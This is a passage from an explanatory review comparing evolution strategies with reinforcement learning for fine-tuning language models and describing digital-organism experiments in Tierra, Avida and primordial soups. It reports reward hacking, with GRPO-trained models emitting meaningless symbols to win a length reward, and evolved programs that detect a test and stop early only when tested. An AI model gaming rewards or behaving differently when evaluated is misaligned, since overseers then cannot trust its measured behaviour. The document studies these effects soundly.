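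Later that year, Felipe Petroski Such and colleagues showed in *Deep Neuroevolution* that a genetic algorithm could train networks with about four million weights to play Atari games. In each generation, the algorithm kept the best 20 of 1,000 networks as parents and made each child by copying one parent and adding random noise to its weights, without recombination. It also carried over one network unchanged, which it chose by replaying the ten best for 30 more episodes each so that a single lucky score wouldn't decide the choice.

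Such and colleagues compared four methods on 13 games: the genetic algorithm, ES, A3C and DQN, which learns to predict the future reward of each action. Each method came first on three or four games. DQN needed 200 million frames of play and 7 to 10 days. The genetic algorithm used a billion frames, but finished in about an hour on 720 cores or four hours on one desktop computer. On some games, picking the best of many random networks beat DQN or A3C, so a good score on those games is weak evidence for any learning method. The simulated humanoid also learned to walk with the genetic algorithm, but this took many times as much computation as with ES.

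### Language models with billions of parameters

These networks had at most a few million weights, and the ES experiments used populations of 10,000 or more. In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned language models with up to 8 billion weights using only 30 variants per update. Most researchers had assumed ES could not work on a language model with a thousand times as many weights as the earlier networks.

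Qiu and colleagues' main task was Countdown. A typical problem is to make 950 from 100, 50, 6 and 3, which can be solved with 100 × (6 + 3) + 50. In each of 500 updates, all 30 variants attempted the same 200 training problems, for a total of 3 million answers. The reinforcement learning runs received the same number. Each ES variant chose its most probable next token, so variants differed in score only because their weights differed. The trained models were then tested on 2,000 other problems.

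The experiments used models from two families with public weights, Alibaba's Qwen2.5 and Meta's Llama 3. The table gives the percentage of problems solved before training, after the best of five reinforcement learning set-ups, and after evolution strategies (ES).

| Model | Before | Best reinforcement learning | ES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 0.1 | 13.5 | 14.4 |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 0.7 | 31.0 | 37.3 |
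| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 10.0 | 43.8 | 60.5 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 31.2 | 57.5 | 66.8 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 0.4 | 14.9 | 16.8 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 3.2 | 47.8 | 51.6 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 8.1 | 51.3 | 61.2 |

Evolution strategies (ES) outperformed reinforcement learning in every comparison, using the same settings for all seven models. On mathematics problems, Qiu and colleagues found that models trained with ES scored about the same as three published models that other groups had trained by reinforcement learning. On one set of 500 problems, ES raised accuracy from 53 per cent to between 77 and 81 per cent, while the published models scored between 78 and 81 per cent.

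Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, reran the comparison with the same ES program and got the opposite ranking. They trained two of the smaller models on Countdown and three sets of mathematics problems, again with 200 training examples per task. GRPO was ahead in seven of the eight comparisons. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, it led by 3 to 4 percentage points on every task. For Llama-3.2-1B, the two methods scored within 4 points of each other on the mathematics problems, but on Countdown GRPO reached 37.6 per cent and ES 15.2.

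### Why the studies disagree

Both studies trained the same two models on Countdown, so their accuracies can be set side by side.

| Model and method | Qiu and colleagues | Abdi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, ES | 16.8 | 15.2 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, GRPO | at most 14.9 | 37.6 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, ES | 37.3 | 53.0 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, GRPO | at most 31.0 | 56.4 |

For the Llama model, the two studies have nearly the same ES results and differ mainly in how well GRPO performed. For the Qwen model, both methods scored far higher in the second study, partly because of the prompt format. Abdi and colleagues found that putting the problems in Qwen's standard chat format improved ES on this task.

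The studies also measured accuracy differently. Abdi and colleagues report the highest validation accuracy that each run reached, while Qiu and colleagues tested each model after a fixed amount of training. The highest of many measurements tends to be inflated by chance, but this can hardly explain a gap of 22 points.

GRPO's set-up is a likelier cause. For six of the seven models, Qiu and colleagues ran their strongest baseline in VERL, a widely used software library, with its standard settings for mathematics tasks. They tuned only the other, mostly weaker baselines, and tried just four combinations of settings. Abdi and colleagues also used VERL, but with 30 answers per prompt instead of 8 and much smaller batches. Neither study changed these settings one at a time, so it is unclear which mattered.

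A third comparison supports this explanation. Hoy and colleagues tried four learning rates for GRPO on a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters, and the best was ten times the rate in Qiu and colleagues' VERL runs. At that rate, GRPO solved 74.5 per cent of Countdown problems, compared with 75.1 per cent for ES after 100 updates. ES was also slightly ahead on mathematics and reading comprehension, but behind on chemistry, with 68.1 per cent against GRPO's 74.9. After 300 updates, ES led on all four tasks.

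However, Hoy and colleagues estimate that ES used 3.7 times as much computation as GRPO for 100 updates and 11 times as much for 300. GRPO needs more computation per answer because it also has to backpropagate through each one, so giving both methods the same number of answers doesn't equalize their computation. Ba and colleagues matched total computation instead, and GRPO had the higher average accuracy in all four of their models when each model gave one answer per problem.

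The large lead in the first study therefore probably reflects weak baselines more than an advantage of ES. With about 30 variants and hardly any tuning, ES still usually comes within a few points of a well-tuned policy gradient. The clearest exception is Llama-3.2-1B on Countdown. This model solved almost none of the problems before training, and when nearly all variants fail, their scores differ too little for selection to be effective.

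The form of the reward also affects how many variants ES needs. Cho and Han, in *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning*, note that training succeeds with a population of one when the reward is based on the probability that the model gives to the correct text, but often needs about 30 when the reward only marks answers right or wrong. They attribute the difference largely to the reward and its normalisation, since right-or-wrong marks often leave variants with equal scores, which give the update no direction.

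### A random walk through the weights

ES and GRPO reached similar accuracy in Hoy and colleagues' experiments, but ES moved the weights 87 to 107 times as far. Most of that distance is a random walk, whose length can be calculated from a single weight.

If a weight has no effect on the score, each update moves it at random. With a step size *α* of 0.00075 and *N* = 30 variants, the weight typically moves by *α*/√*N*, or 0.000137, per update.

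In a random walk, the typical distance grows with the square root of the number of steps, so after 100 updates the weight is about 0.00137 from its starting value. The model has 4.02 billion weights, and multiplying 0.00137 by the square root of that number, about 63,400, gives a distance of about 87 for the whole model.

This matches the distance Hoy and colleagues measured, and the calculation has no adjustable constant. It also uses no information about the task, so a run with random rewards should have moved the model about as far.

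They repeated the test in runs of 500 updates on two models. In the Qwen model, the squared distance grew 3.6 per cent more slowly than predicted, while in a Llama model with 3 billion parameters it grew 2.4 per cent faster. The large weight matrices followed the prediction closely, but the normalisation layers, which contain few weights and rescale the signals passing through the network, did not. Their squared drift averaged 1.75 times the prediction in Qwen and 0.4 times in Llama.

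Learning seems to depend on a small part of the total change in the weights. Ba and colleagues found that the largest changes under ES were mostly in normalisation and attention layers. Resetting most of the smaller changes to zero had little effect on accuracy in the trained task. Hoy and colleagues mixed the weights of their ES and GRPO models in different proportions. The mixtures did about as well as the originals and sometimes better, so the long random movement had not taken ES to a separate peak.

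### Forgetting

A weight that doesn't matter for Countdown may matter for other tasks. If so, the random walk can damage abilities that Countdown doesn't test, and selection on the Countdown score will not correct the damage.

Abdi and colleagues were the first to report that ES can damage a model's earlier abilities. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on Countdown and, during training, tested it on HellaSwag, where a model must choose the most plausible continuation of a text. Under ES, Countdown accuracy stopped improving after about 200 updates, but HellaSwag accuracy kept falling and ended about 10 per cent below its best level. HellaSwag accuracy stayed stable under GRPO. This evidence covers one model, one training task and one test of earlier abilities.

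Hoy and colleagues trained models on four tasks in sequence. Their Llama model solved 37 per cent of Countdown problems just after ES training on that task, and 20 per cent after training on the other three. With GRPO, the corresponding figures were 38 and 40 per cent. ES also reduced the Qwen model's accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 77.5 to 73.8 per cent, but the model got slightly better at following instructions. When they ran ES for 300 updates per task instead of 100, performance on earlier tasks fell much more.

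Schweighofer, Hayes and colleagues, who work at the same laboratory as Qiu, found in *Overcoming Forgetting in LLM Fine-Tuning with Evolution Strategies* (2026) that lost abilities often return. During training on Countdown, HellaSwag accuracy fell by 8 points over 300 updates but recovered fully by the end of the run. They also found that a model trained with GRPO on a logic task lost much of its accuracy on school mathematics. Across all their settings, however, the median change in earlier abilities was −2.5 points for ES and +0.3 for GRPO.

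The random-walk formula predicts that a larger population should reduce the drift, because the squared distance is proportional to 1/*N*. Schweighofer and colleagues tested this on Countdown with three runs for each population size.

| Variants per update | Change in Countdown accuracy | Average change on other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | +45.3 | −5.2 |
| 128 | +48.6 | −0.6 |
| 256 | +48.4 | +0.3 |

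The loss disappeared while the gain on Countdown remained. The runs with 30 variants differed widely, with a standard deviation of 4.7 points in the average change, but the trend matches the formula's prediction. A population of 256 needs about 8.5 times as much computation per update as one of 30. Schweighofer and colleagues therefore propose pulling the weights back towards their starting values during training, which takes less computation. They report that this protects earlier abilities about as well as a large population does.

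Ba and colleagues dispute that large movements cause forgetting. Their ES models moved 41 to 44 times as far as their GRPO models, yet after training on school mathematics, the three ES models' average accuracy on five other tasks changed by only +0.1, +1.5 and −0.5 points. They suspect that Abdi and colleagues' model overfitted its small training set. Overfitting may be part of the explanation, but Schweighofer and colleagues also used only 200 training examples, and a larger population was enough to remove the forgetting. How much a model forgets probably depends both on how far it moves during training and on how sensitive its other abilities are to that movement. In Ba and colleagues' runs, GRPO improved the other tasks slightly more than ES did, by 0.7, 2.3 and 0.9 points.

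### One answer or many attempts

Training can raise a model's average accuracy on a single attempt while making it less likely to solve some problems even once in many attempts. Suppose a model solves one problem in 50 per cent of attempts and another in 5 per cent. With 32 attempts at each, it will almost certainly solve the first and has an 81 per cent chance of solving the second. If training changes the success rates to 95 and 0.5 per cent, average accuracy on one attempt rises from 27.5 to about 48 per cent, but the chance of solving the second problem within 32 attempts drops to 15 per cent. The share of problems that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts is called pass@k. It matters most where a program can check the answers, as in mathematics or coding.

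Policy gradients can cause this narrowing because they repeatedly make already successful answers more probable. In August 2026, Ba and colleagues published a study of whether ES does the same. They trained three models on school mathematics and tested them on six tasks. They trained a fourth model, which DeepSeek had already trained to reason at length, on harder mathematics and tested it on four sets of mathematics problems. Each cell gives the average percentage of problems solved in one attempt and then within 32 attempts.

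| Model | Before | GRPO | ES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 41.0 / 80.2 | 42.9 / 79.9 | 41.5 / 80.9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 44.1 / 78.6 | 47.1 / 77.0 | 45.9 / 80.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 60.1 / 83.0 | 61.0 / 81.5 | 59.6 / 83.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 47.7 / 77.4 | 52.9 / 78.0 | 49.9 / 78.9 |

In every model, GRPO scored higher with one attempt and ES scored higher with 32, by about 1 to 3.4 points. In the three models trained on school mathematics, GRPO ended below the untrained model at both 16 and 32 attempts in 15 of 18 comparisons. However, ES barely changed Qwen2.5-7B's average score, which fell by half a point with one attempt and rose by a tenth of a point with 32.

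Ba and colleagues attribute the advantage to the variety in an ES population. If one variant solves a problem 90 per cent of the time and another 10 per cent, one answer from each gives a 91 per cent chance of at least one success. Two answers from a single model with the average rate of 50 per cent give a 75 per cent chance. But ES discards its variants and keeps a single updated parent, so this calculation doesn't directly apply to the trained model. They prove that the parent also benefits if its success rates are close enough to those of a score-weighted mixture of the variants. ES could therefore widen coverage, but may not always do so.

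*Beyond the Best Guess* (Hayes, Meyerson and colleagues, 2026), another study from Qiu's laboratory, found the same pattern in models with up to 32 billion parameters. On school mathematics, reinforcement learning did better with one attempt, the two methods were typically level with two, and ES did better with more. ES also outperformed the untrained model at every number of attempts up to 128. For the larger models, Hayes and colleagues compared ES with published models from other groups, so differences in training may explain some of the gap. Still, two separate groups have now found broader coverage with ES.

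Ba and colleagues also combined the methods, training the DeepSeek model first with ES and then with GRPO, for half the training each. It scored 52.3 per cent with one attempt and 79.2 per cent within 32, so it kept most of GRPO's gain with one attempt and slightly exceeded ES with 32.

### Reward hacking

Qiu and colleagues also claim that ES is less prone to reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the scoring rule. Their evidence is one experiment in which they trained Qwen2.5-7B to give short answers. The reward was highest when an answer had exactly as many characters as the shortest correct one, and fell with each extra or missing character. It did not depend on whether the answer was correct, so any single character earned the highest reward for "Solve: 3 + 5 =".

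Training used two prompts, and testing used eight others, such as a question about the capital of France. Each setting had four runs of 1,000 updates. GRPO can include a penalty for KL divergence from the original model. With no penalty or a very small one, some GRPO runs hacked the reward by producing short strings of meaningless symbols. ES never did this, although it had no such penalty and its rewards were about as high. But a slightly larger penalty stopped the hacking in GRPO, and the average reward was then 0.911, close to the best ES result of 0.919. The GRPO models in that setting had moved further from the original, with a KL divergence of 1.59, compared with 0.81 for ES.

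Qiu and colleagues give two reasons why ES might lead to less reward hacking than GRPO. First, GRPO adds randomness at every token, which gives it many chances to produce a symbol that happens to earn a high reward. Second, ES improves the average score of many variants of the model, so it avoids solutions that work only at one precise setting of the weights. They argue that hacks are usually this fragile.

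Both reasons are plausible, but they depend on the task. ES favours broad peaks, but a broad peak may not be the honest solution. Answering every question with one short word, right or wrong, would earn nearly the maximum reward here, and a model would probably keep doing this after small changes to its weights. Qiu and colleagues report only reward and KL divergence for these runs, so fluent but wrong answers could have gone unnoticed. They cite earlier work by Lehman and colleagues as support, but that work concerned the robustness of walking robots to changed weights, not reward hacking.

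The ES variants also always chose the most probable token, while GRPO sampled at random. With 30 answers to each of two prompts, 1,000 updates produce 60,000 answers, so a meaningless symbol that opens one answer in 1,000 would appear about 60 times. GRPO could reinforce it each time, but an ES variant would output it only if the noise in its weights made it the most probable token. Some of the difference may therefore come from how the models generated text during training rather than from evolution itself.

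Four runs without hacking are also weak statistical evidence. If ES hacked the reward in half of all runs, four clean runs would still occur 6 per cent of the time. Even the pooled results of all 12 runs from the three ES settings are compatible with a true hacking rate of 22 per cent at the usual 95 per cent level.

Qiu and colleagues also suggest that models fine-tuned with ES are less likely to lose the ethical guardrails of the original model. They did not test this, and the results on forgetting are evidence against it. Hoy and colleagues measured how much each stage of training shifted a model's answers on tasks not trained in that stage. This shift averaged 0.53 times the shift on the trained task under ES and 0.23 times under GRPO, although the three ES runs differed widely. A low KL divergence on the trained task therefore doesn't show that the model's other behaviour is intact.

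A stronger test would use several tasks with known flaws in their scoring rules, including flaws that a model can exploit in a broad, robust way. It would compare models that had reached the same reward, using a separate measure of what the designers wanted that was hidden from both training methods. Both methods should choose tokens in the same way and use the same amount of computation, and GRPO should have a well-chosen KL penalty. The test would also need many more runs, because showing with 95 per cent confidence that ES hacks a given task in fewer than one run in 20 takes 59 runs with no hacks.

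## Experiments with programs that copy themselves

In the experiments described so far, the experimenter's software scored each agent and then made the copies. Digital organisms are programs that copy themselves by running instructions that read their code and write it elsewhere in memory. They compete for memory and processor time, and those that copy themselves faster become more common without anyone scoring them. Their reproductive fitness depends on their behaviour and on how the surrounding system shares out these resources.

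### Tierra

The biologist Thomas Ray built the best-known early system of this kind, Tierra. *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (Ray, 1991) describes a block of memory with room for about 60,000 instructions, where programs take turns running, each on its own simulated processor. When the memory is about 80 per cent full, the system starts deleting programs, beginning with those that are old or have caused many errors. It mutates programs by flipping bits at random.

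Ray wrote the first program by hand. This ancestor has 80 instructions and does nothing except copy itself. It searches for markers at its beginning and end, subtracts one address from the other to get its length, and reserves a block of memory of that size. Then it calls a procedure that copies the code into the block, one instruction at a time. The first copy takes 839 steps.

The markers are patterns of four do-nothing instructions, and a single flipped bit can turn the marker for the copying procedure into the marker for the end. A program with this mutation calculates its length as 45, so its offspring contains only the first 45 instructions and lacks the copying procedure. The offspring cannot reproduce in isolation, but Tierra lets programs execute one another's code, though not overwrite it. When the offspring calls the missing procedure, the system finds the matching marker in a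 nearby program and runs the procedure there.

Ray called these short programs parasites. They had less code to copy, so they outcompeted the ancestor while it was common. When their hosts became rare, most parasites were too far from a host's copying procedure to reproduce, and the hosts recovered. Some hosts with 79 instructions were resistant. When Ray placed a 45-instruction parasite between two of them, its descendants soon disappeared. A 51-instruction parasite later overcame this resistance. Other hosts, called hyper-parasites, redirected a parasite's processor to copy the host instead, and drove the parasites extinct.

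Ray wrote that freely evolving organisms can "invent their own fitness functions". More literally, each type's reproductive fitness depended on which other types were nearby, as in the prisoner's dilemma, and mutation kept adding new types.

Ray still influenced the outcome through the rule for sharing processor time. Equal shares favour short programs, which finish a copy sooner. When selection favoured small size, one lineage shrank to 22 instructions and needed only 146 steps per copy. When Ray made the shares proportional to length, programs of 400 to 800 instructions eventually took over in several long runs. Two communities died out soon after their programs grew even longer, probably because each copy contained too many mutations.

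### Avida

Avida, which Christoph Adami, Charles Ofria and C. Titus Brown created at the California Institute of Technology in 1993, gives researchers more control. *Evolving Digital Ecological Networks* explains that researchers can define computing tasks and give extra processor time to programs that perform them, so those programs copy themselves faster.

Each program has its own simulated processor and a genome written with a set of 26 instructions. It must copy this genome one instruction at a time, and errors occasionally occur. The programs live on a grid, one per cell. The system puts each offspring in its parent's cell or an adjacent one and deletes the previous occupant. The population therefore stays the same size, and slow copiers tend to lose their cells to the offspring of faster ones.

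In *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (2003), Lenski, Ofria and colleagues used nine logic functions as tasks. A program reads strings of 32 bits, combines them and outputs the result. If all 32 bits of the output are correct for one of the functions, the system multiplies the program's processor time by a set factor. It does this only once per function in a program's lifetime.

The only logical operation among the 26 instructions is NAND, which gives 0 if both inputs are 1, and 1 otherwise. The reward factor is 2 for functions that need one NAND, and it doubles with each further NAND required. The hardest function, EQU, gives a 1 wherever two strings agree. It needs at least five NANDs, so its factor is 32.

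These factors multiply, so a program that performs all nine functions gets 2<sup>25</sup>, or about 34 million, times the processor time of an equally long program that performs none. The rewards work much like a fitness function, except that programs must make their own copies. Lenski and colleagues wrote a 19-instruction program that performs EQU but cannot copy itself, so it would leave no offspring in Avida, however much processor time it received.

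### How the hardest function evolved

Every population started with 3,600 identical copies of a 50-instruction ancestor that could copy itself but performed no logic functions. Each population ran for the time the ancestor would need to produce about 16,000 generations.

| Functions that earned extra time | Populations that evolved EQU |
|---|---|
| All nine | 23 of 50 (46%) |
| All except one or two of the simpler ones | 124 of 360 (34%) |
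| EQU only | 0 of 50 |

Without rewards for simpler functions, a program one mutation away from EQU had no advantage over a program with no logic at all, much as in the needle-in-a-haystack problem. These populations tested 21.5 million genotypes on average, compared with 12.2 million in the populations with all nine rewards, so a lack of attempts doesn't explain their failure. But no particular simpler function was essential. Lenski and colleagues tried all 36 ways of leaving out the rewards for one or two of them, and EQU evolved at least once in each case. The drop from 46 to 34 per cent could be due to chance.

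The researchers traced the whole line of descent in one successful population. EQU appeared at the 111th step, counting only generations in which the offspring differed from its parent. Of these steps, 45 raised reproductive fitness, 48 had no effect and 18 lowered it.

Most of the harmful mutations reduced fitness by less than 3 per cent, and they may have spread only because helpful mutations soon followed in the same genomes. Two cut fitness by more than half. In one case, the next mutation repaired the damage. The other mutation, at step 110, destroyed the program's ability to perform the NAND function. Only two programs ever had this damaged genotype, but the next mutation produced EQU. When Lenski and colleagues reversed step 110 in the first program with EQU, the program lost EQU, so the harmful mutation had been necessary.

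In five of the 23 lineages that reached EQU, the change just before the one that produced EQU was harmful, and in three of those five, EQU depended on that harmful change. A search that rejects every child worse than its parent, such as the (1+1) algorithm, could have taken these routes only by making both changes at once. In Avida, a damaged program can survive long enough to reproduce if its neighbours' offspring happen to land elsewhere.

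The first program to perform EQU had 60 instructions, and removing any one of 35 of them destroyed the function. Of these 35, 22 also served simpler functions, which helps to explain how a single mutation could complete a function that needed so many instructions.

Lenski and colleagues expected some readers to object that they had rigged the experiment by rewarding the intermediate steps. They replied that evolutionary theory requires complex features to build on simpler useful ones. This is a good answer to doubts about whether complex organs can evolve, but it is less reassuring to anyone who hopes to evolve a capable agent without knowing the intermediate steps, because the researchers chose both the steps and their rewards.

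### Survival of the flattest

When programs compete only by copying, a slower copier can beat a faster one if the mutation rate is high enough. Wilke, Wang and colleagues (2001) showed this in Avida in *Evolution of digital organisms at high mutation rates*. They evolved two populations from each of 40 ancestors, in identical environments except that one population had four times the mutation rate of the other. In 12 of the 40 pairs, the most common program from the low-mutation population copied itself more than 1.5 times as fast as the most common program from the high-mutation population. They then made the two programs in each of these 12 pairs compete at a range of mutation rates. The slower program won at sufficiently high mutation rates in all 12 pairs.

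Suppose that a fast program makes 1.5 copies in the time a slow one makes 1. Mutations disable 80 per cent of the fast program's copies but only 20 per cent of the slow program's, and all other mutations are harmless. The table shows how many working copies each program produces in that time.

| Chance that a copy contains a mutation | Fast program | Slow program |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.38 | 0.98 |
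| 50% | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 90% | 0.42 | 0.82 |

If more than half of the copies contain a mutation, the slow program leaves more working descendants. Biologists picture the fast genotype on a high, narrow fitness peak and the slower one on a lower, flatter peak, and call this effect "survival of the flattest". Evolution strategies with large noise favour broad peaks for a similar reason.

The fastest copier therefore wins only if most copies still work. At high mutation rates, it is wrong to predict the winner from copying speed alone or to assume that each program maximises its own number of offspring. Wilke and colleagues describe selection as favouring the cloud of genotypes, linked by mutation, with the highest average replication rate. According to Caltech's announcement of the study, they expected that asexual bacteria under the same stresses would probably behave similarly.

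Selection does not always favour tolerance of mutation. Kumawat, Lalejini and colleagues (2024), in *Evolution takes multiple paths to evolvability when facing environmental change*, found that self-copying programs in changing environments became better at adapting in two ways. Some evolved genomes in which mutations readily restored adaptations to earlier environments. Populations also evolved higher mutation rates, which helped them adapt to entirely new environments.

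### Self-copying programs from random code

Tierra and Avida start with a hand-written ancestor, but self-copying programs can also arise from random code. *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025) recounts that John Koza found some by random search among programs written in Lisp.

In *Computational Life* (2024), Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues filled a simulated "soup" with 131,072 random programs of 64 bytes each. They used a variant of Brainfuck, a minimal programming language, in which only 10 of the 256 possible byte values are instructions. Their software repeatedly picks two programs, joins them end to end, runs the result and splits it in two again. The software doesn't score or copy programs, but the running code can overwrite any part of either one.

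Self-copying programs took over the soup within 16,000 rounds in 40 per cent of 1,000 runs. They did so about as often without random mutations. They took over within the first 128 rounds in only 3 of 1,000 runs, so the initial random programs seldom included a successful copier. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues concluded that self-copying programs arise mainly because programs modify themselves and one another.

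Two members of the team took part in a later study that casts doubt on how much interaction helps. The first study had detected only takeovers, which are easy to spot because a soup full of copies compresses well. Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), in *BFF*, built a detector for single self-copying programs. It lets a program copy itself several times in a row next to random code and checks how much of the program survives. They then measured how many programs each method tried on average before the first self-copying one appeared.

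| Source of programs | Programs tested |
|---|---|
| Interaction in the soup | 5 million |
| Random bytes, all values equally likely | 29 million |
| Random bytes, half of them instructions | 450,000 |
| The same, with the value 64 grouped with the instructions | 94,000 |

Letting programs interact found copiers about six times as fast as guessing with every byte value equally likely, but guessing from a suitable mix of bytes was far faster. That mix relies on human knowledge that a byte with the value 64 can point to the start of the partner program, where the copy has to go. Gradual mutation with the same mix also worked, and with 1 byte in 200 mutated per round, the first copier appeared after 1.9 million programs.

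Copiers still can't spread without interaction, because a program that never runs next to another has nowhere to put its copy. In some runs, Knierim and colleagues stopped the soup from combining pieces of code that had themselves been assembled from smaller pieces. Self-copying programs still appeared but didn't take over. These runs separate the appearance of the first copier from the spread of copiers, which the first study had measured together. Variation produces the first copier, and only then can selection favour programs for how well they copy.

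The programming language also affects whether self-copying programs arise. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues found that such programs arose much faster in a version of the language Forth, where a single byte can copy itself. In SUBLEQ, a language with only one kind of instruction, none appeared in billions of executions. The shortest copier they could write by hand in SUBLEQ was 60 bytes long. A variant of SUBLEQ allowed a 25-byte copier, but none arose from random code there either. Hand-written copiers did spread in both SUBLEQ and the variant, so the obstacle was getting a first copier to arise.

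### Copying and problem-solving together

In *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup*, Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues (2026) added tasks to a primordial soup of programs. They started with 524,288 random programs of 32 bytes in the machine code of the Z80 microprocessor and divided them into 32 groups, each with a different polynomial to calculate. The system tests each program on three inputs. Three correct answers raise the program's chance of running with a partner from 30 per cent to as much as 100 per cent. The test does not copy programs, so a solution can spread only if the program containing it also copies itself.

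Both abilities evolved, but copying at first displaced problem-solving. The earliest successful copiers were long chains of instructions that moved two bytes at a time. They filled all 32 bytes and left no room for arithmetic, so the number of solved tasks fell as they spread. They were later replaced by copiers based on LDIR, a Z80 instruction that copies a whole block of memory. These needed only a few bytes, and the number of solved tasks then grew. LDIR copiers also took over in runs without tasks, though more slowly. They tolerate mutations better than the long chains do, so this is another case of robustness helping a program spread.

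As in the Avida experiment, hard tasks depended on easier ones. When 5 per cent of pairings were made regardless of group, programs evolved that could calculate quadratic and cubic polynomials. With no pairings between groups, none could calculate anything harder than linear ones. Cicala and colleagues also tried giving the entire population one task at a time, and the programs solved at most 15 of the simplest tasks. Partial credit for answers close to the right number made no significant difference. A close answer is apparently a poor guide to how close a program's code is to a solution, while code that solves a simpler polynomial is useful material for solving a harder one.

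Programs also adapted to the test itself. When Cicala and colleagues penalised long running times during tests, programs evolved to stop as soon as they had the answer. In a minority of runs, they stopped early only when tested. One processor register held the test input, usually a number above zero, during tests, but always held zero when two programs were paired. The programs used this difference to stop early in the test and still copy themselves afterwards. In a related effect, some Avida organisms stopped replicating when tested.

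In a control experiment, the system copied the programs, as in an ordinary genetic algorithm. These programs solved more of the hard tasks because they could use all 32 bytes for calculation and passed on their code intact. Programs that had to evolve their own copying reached solutions by more varied routes, but this did not make them better at the tasks. Requiring programs to copy themselves is therefore a disadvantage when the goal is a capable agent.

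### How complex the behaviour became

Ray hoped for open-ended evolution, in which new forms keep appearing instead of the population settling into a final state. He considered it one of two requirements for life, along with self-replication, and believed Tierra showed it. In *Open-Ended Artificial Evolution*, Standish later measured whether Tierra's programs had become more complex. He estimated how many different instruction sequences would behave the same way towards other programs as a given program does. The fewer there are, the more of the program's code matters.

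Over a run of 6 billion instructions, some programs grew from 80 instructions to 526, but complexity did not increase. The ancestor's complexity was equivalent to about 70 instructions, the highest of the 26 types that Standish measured. A later program with 397 instructions had a complexity of only about 34, so most of its code made no difference to its behaviour. This was a single run, and Standish notes that a longer one might have turned out differently. *Perspectives for Strong Artificial Life* describes the same pattern in other systems, where adaptation continues for a while and then stalls.

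Standish suspects that the programs quickly run out of useful adaptations in a simple environment. In Tierra, the environment consists mostly of other programs, and the most effective adaptations were ways of copying with less code or using another program's code. Avida's programs did become more complex when researchers supplied a sequence of tasks, but the task list then limits which functions they can gain. In *The genotype-phenotype map of an evolving digital organism* (2017), Fortuna, Zaman and colleagues studied a version of Avida with about 10<sup>141</sup> possible genotypes but only 512 phenotypes, one for each combination of nine logic functions. A program that performs all nine can still become a faster or more robust copier, but it has no further function to acquire.

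Richer environments can produce more interesting behaviour. In *A Case Study of the De Novo Evolution*, Grabowski, Bryson and colleagues (2013) evolved Avida organisms in environments where good decisions required information about past experience. One population evolved a way to count its steps, although counting improved fitness only indirectly. Such counting is a simple form of memory, and among the most sophisticated behaviours in these experiments. In Cicala and colleagues' extended runs with 64 groups, 32-byte programs calculated polynomials up to the sixth degree. The researchers regard the programs' length and their inability to cooperate on a task as limits.

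These abilities are far from general intelligence. Even the logic functions evolved only where researchers rewarded them with processor time. Without that reward, selection was for copying alone, and Tierra's programs often became shorter. The experiments are also tiny compared with biological evolution, with at most a few hundred thousand short programs in simple environments, so they give little indication of what much larger experiments could produce.

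## Experiments in which evolution sets what agents learn to pursue

Most of the agents described so far either kept the behaviour they inherited or learned from a reward that a person had written. An agent can also inherit its reward function, the rule that turns what happens to it into rewards, along with other traits such as its body and starting weights. Each agent uses reinforcement learning during its life to find behaviour that earns a lot of this reward, while selection acts on the inherited traits across generations. A reward function spreads if the agents that learn from it leave more offspring than others.

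In the strict version of this arrangement, offspring inherit the reward function but nothing their parents learned. Learning can nevertheless change which genes spread.

### Learning that guides evolution

The psychologist James Mark Baldwin proposed in 1896 that learning can influence evolution, and biologists now call this the Baldwin effect. *How Learning Can Guide Evolution* (Hinton and Nowlan, 1987) simulates an extreme case. Each organism has a neural network with 20 possible connections, and only one exact pattern of connections is useful. Each connection has a gene that makes it present, makes it absent, or leaves it open. The organism has 1,000 learning trials. In each trial it sets its open connections at random, and it stops if it finds the useful pattern. The sooner it succeeds, the more offspring it can expect, up to 20 times as many as an organism that never succeeds.

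Without learning, only one pattern in 1,048,576 has any advantage, and the simulated populations never solved the problem. The table shows how learning changes this for organisms whose other genes are all correct.

| Connections left open | Chance of success in 1,000 trials | Expected relative fitness |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.1% | 1.01 |
| 15 | 3% | 1.3 |
| 10 | 62% | 7.9 |
| 5 | almost 100% | 19.4 |
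| 0 | 100% | 20 |

Ten correct genes raise fitness almost eightfold here, but would be worthless to an organism that could not learn. Houghton (2024) writes in *Cooperation as well as learning* that learning gives value to a partial set of the required genes. Each further correct gene shortens the search, so later generations inherit connections that their ancestors had to learn, although learning never changes an organism's genes. Selection pressure weakens towards the end, since genetically fixing the last five connections raises fitness by only 3 per cent, and Hinton and Nowlan saw little selection for it. They also point out that the effect matters only where evolution would otherwise face a hard search.

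Agrim Gupta and colleagues found a Baldwin effect in simulated bodies in 2021. They evolved populations of 576 jointed bodies, each of which learned to move from scratch over 5 million steps of reinforcement learning. Bodies then competed in groups of four on their performance after learning, and the winner's offspring inherited a mutated copy of its body but none of its learned control. Within about ten generations, the bodies needed roughly half as much learning to reach the same performance. The researchers did not select directly for fast learning, though fast learners have an advantage when every body gets the same amount of practice. Bodies that evolved on difficult terrain also tended to learn new tasks better than those that evolved on flat ground.

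In that experiment, the researchers wrote the reward, and Hinton and Nowlan assumed that their organisms could recognise the useful network when they found it. Batali and Grundy (1996), in *Modeling the Evolution of Motivation*, argue that learning can improve an animal's behaviour only if the animal has an innate way of evaluating how its actions affect its reproductive fitness, and that this must evolve along with the behaviour it evaluates. Their example is pain, which accompanies many kinds of damage and which animals tend to avoid. In a reinforcement learner, the reward function provides this evaluation.

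### The best reward is often not fitness

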